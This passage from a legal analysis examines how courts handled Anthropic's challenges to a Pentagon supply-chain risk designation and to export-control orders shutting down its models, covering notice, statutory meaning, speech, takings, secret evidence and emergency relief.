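Notice would have given Anthropic a chance to correct a basic mistake in Michael's memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then dropped that argument and said that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, so the government had time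 to hear from the company before acting.

Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting before giving notice. For example, a suspected terrorist group will move its money if the government warns that it is about to freeze it. The 2018 law also has a faster procedure for urgent national security cases. The D.C. Circuit's majority upheld the Pentagon's use of it, but Anthropic says in its rehearing petition that Hegseth skipped steps Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

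A company can win this argument and still gain little, as when the D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's case back to the Pentagon but left the company on the list in the meantime.

### Whether the statute covers the measure

Under section 3252, a supply-chain risk has to involve an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise "subvert" it. Lin read this as describing covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so in her view the company didn't fit the definition.

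Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but his letters contained no such explanation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

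The 2018 law covers a risk from "any person", not only an adversary, and uses "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

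Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting people who use deception to undermine government systems. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement between the courts. The phrase "any person" gives the majority some real support. But Henderson's reading seems better, because a license term that both sides have read and discussed would be out of place in a list that begins with sabotage. Nearly all commercial software restricts how it can be used.

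Anthropic's one clear defeat in California was on its separation of powers claim. Citing the steel seizure case, it argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned a few procurement statutes only in passing, and that a president who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic also hadn't shown, as it needed to, that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he has over his own agencies. A president who tells agencies what to stop buying is in a stronger position than Truman was when he took over private steel mills. The defeat made little practical difference because Lin relied on other grounds to block most agencies from carrying out the ban.

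A developer's best argument against an order to shut down a model is probably that the order exceeds what the statute allows. The Supreme Court rejected Trump's emergency tariffs on this ground, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the Campbell power plant order for the same reason. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must also interpret statutes themselves, rather than defer to an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous.

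### Arbitrary decisions and false reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if officials ignored an important issue or gave a reason other than their real one. Courts usually defer to agencies on these questions, but Lin thought the timeline was damning. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

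Lin also found a fear of sabotage hard to reconcile with Hegseth's earlier threat to compel Anthropic to supply the military, and with officials' later dealings with the company. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

### Code and model outputs as speech

Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic's executives said in public. She didn't decide whether Claude's answers are speech, a question that would matter much more if the government ordered a model offline.

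The best-known precedent for treating an export license as censorship is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but federal rules required a license first. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, had no firm deadline, and didn't have to defend a refusal in court.

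Lutnick's June letter had similar flaws, since it required a license, set no end date and gave Anthropic no way to appeal. But *Bernstein* is a weak precedent. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. The panel had also emphasized that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but customers of Fable 5 never saw its code.

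In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and accepted that the government had a good reason to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users. It also gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security.

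An AI developer could argue that its case differs from TikTok's because Congress passed the TikTok law after long debate, while one official can write an export-control letter overnight. The government's reason for banning TikTok also didn't depend on what people posted. If officials shut down a model because of the answers it gives, the developer can argue that they are restricting speech because of its content, which is much harder to justify.

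The developer would first have to persuade a court that a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. Even if other courts hold that such output is speech, the First Amendment is unlikely to protect step-by-step help with a crime.

### Taking of property

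The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The normal remedy for a taking is compensation, so a claim doesn't usually stop the measure. A company seeking more than $10,000 has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where cases often take years.

A temporary shutdown would be a much weaker basis for a takings claim than the government's use of a copied model. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The public lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks. Also in 2002, a federal appeals court refused to compensate a man whose stock options expired while American sanctions on Libya prevented him from exercising them.

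### Deference and secret evidence

When a company challenges a national security measure, the government usually argues that judges should defer to its assessment of the danger. Both courts in the Anthropic cases accepted this principle but applied it very differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be reason enough.

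Lin looked for a specific reason to suspect Anthropic and found none. The government admitted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason was distrust of the company. If distrust were enough, a defense secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult to work with.

In the California case, the government put its entire record on the public docket, so secret evidence wasn't an issue. In other cases, officials can show classified material to the judge without showing it to the company. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its American wind farms had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence but not the classified evidence. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court declined to consider the government's classified evidence.

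Classified evidence could be a serious problem for an AI developer. If the government relies on a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, the developer's engineers may be the people best able to judge whether the test was sound, but they may not be allowed to see it.

### The exemption for export controls

A company fighting an export order can't use several of the arguments that worked for Anthropic in California. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. A court therefore can't set aside an is-informed letter just because it is arbitrary or poorly explained.

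The company can still raise constitutional claims. It can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their legal authority, but that is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the law didn't allow the Commerce Department to blacklist it over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit held that the textile company needed to show a clear violation of a specific legal command, and refused to suspend the listing.

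Anthropic would have faced the same obstacle in June. A judge might have accepted its argument that sending an answer to a foreign customer isn't an export, yet still not found a violation that clear. Its best claim would have been that the Commerce Department skipped the identification process in section 4817, since Congress plainly required it. Even then, the government could have relied on the military-intelligence regulation, which has no such requirement.

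### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the June order on June 23. Some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, had lost access to the models they needed. The company told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

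Lutnick lifted the last controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case usually becomes moot when the government withdraws the measure being challenged. Legion could still have tried to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep suing over his placement on the No Fly List after the FBI had removed him, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. Lin used similar reasoning when the government told her it had stopped enforcing its measures against Anthropic.

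Legion had little reason to keep paying lawyers. It had its models back, and it probably couldn't have recovered its losses, because the federal government is immune from most claims for money unless Congress has agreed to them. The Commerce Department can therefore send another letter like the June one, with no court ruling against the first.

### What a company can win quickly

In the first few weeks, a company can realistically hope for no more than a temporary order suspending the measure. Anthropic got one in California 17 days after it sued. Its request in Washington failed after 30 days, even though the D.C. Circuit acknowledged in its *Order* (2026) that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm and had raised "substantial challenges".

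The judges in Washington compared what each side would lose while the case continued, without deciding whether the designation was lawful. They described Anthropic's losses as "relatively contained" and treated them as mainly financial, since the company hadn't shown that the designation was keeping it from speaking out. On the government's side, they didn't want to make the military keep using an unwanted AI supplier during an active conflict.

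The scope of the measure probably helps explain the different results. The California case covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which threatened billions of dollars of revenue and had no obvious connection to military operations. A company therefore has a better chance of quick relief against the parts of a measure that reach beyond the supposed danger. For example, a court might let its foreign engineers keep working while leaving the rest of an export order in force.

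Both courts took five to seven months to issue a full ruling. Such a ruling can cancel a designation, clear a company's name and set a precedent, but it can't recover the time lost. Lin's ruling also doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

### If the danger were real

Lin's ruling is a poor guide to a case in which a model really is dangerous. Suppose a hosted model is showing attackers how to break into power companies' networks, and the government orders the developer to take it offline. The developer would have little basis for a retaliation claim if officials relied only on the evidence. Officials would not have to give notice first, because the threat would be urgent. A judge weighing the harm to each side would be even less willing to suspend the order than the D.C. Circuit was in April, because wrongly suspending it could leave a region without electricity.

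The D.C. Circuit's September ruling isn't a good guide either. It concerned which products the Pentagon uses in its own systems, and a government has far more freedom in choosing what it buys than in ordering a company to stop serving the public.

A real emergency would weaken the arguments about statutory authority least. Truman lost the steel case during a war, even though a strike was only hours away when he acted. But a judge who finds an order unlawful doesn't have to cancel it immediately. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit found legal errors in a federal decision that a new California power plant depended on, but left the decision in force while the agency corrected it, partly because of the risk of blackouts. A judge could do the same with an order that was keeping a dangerous model offline.
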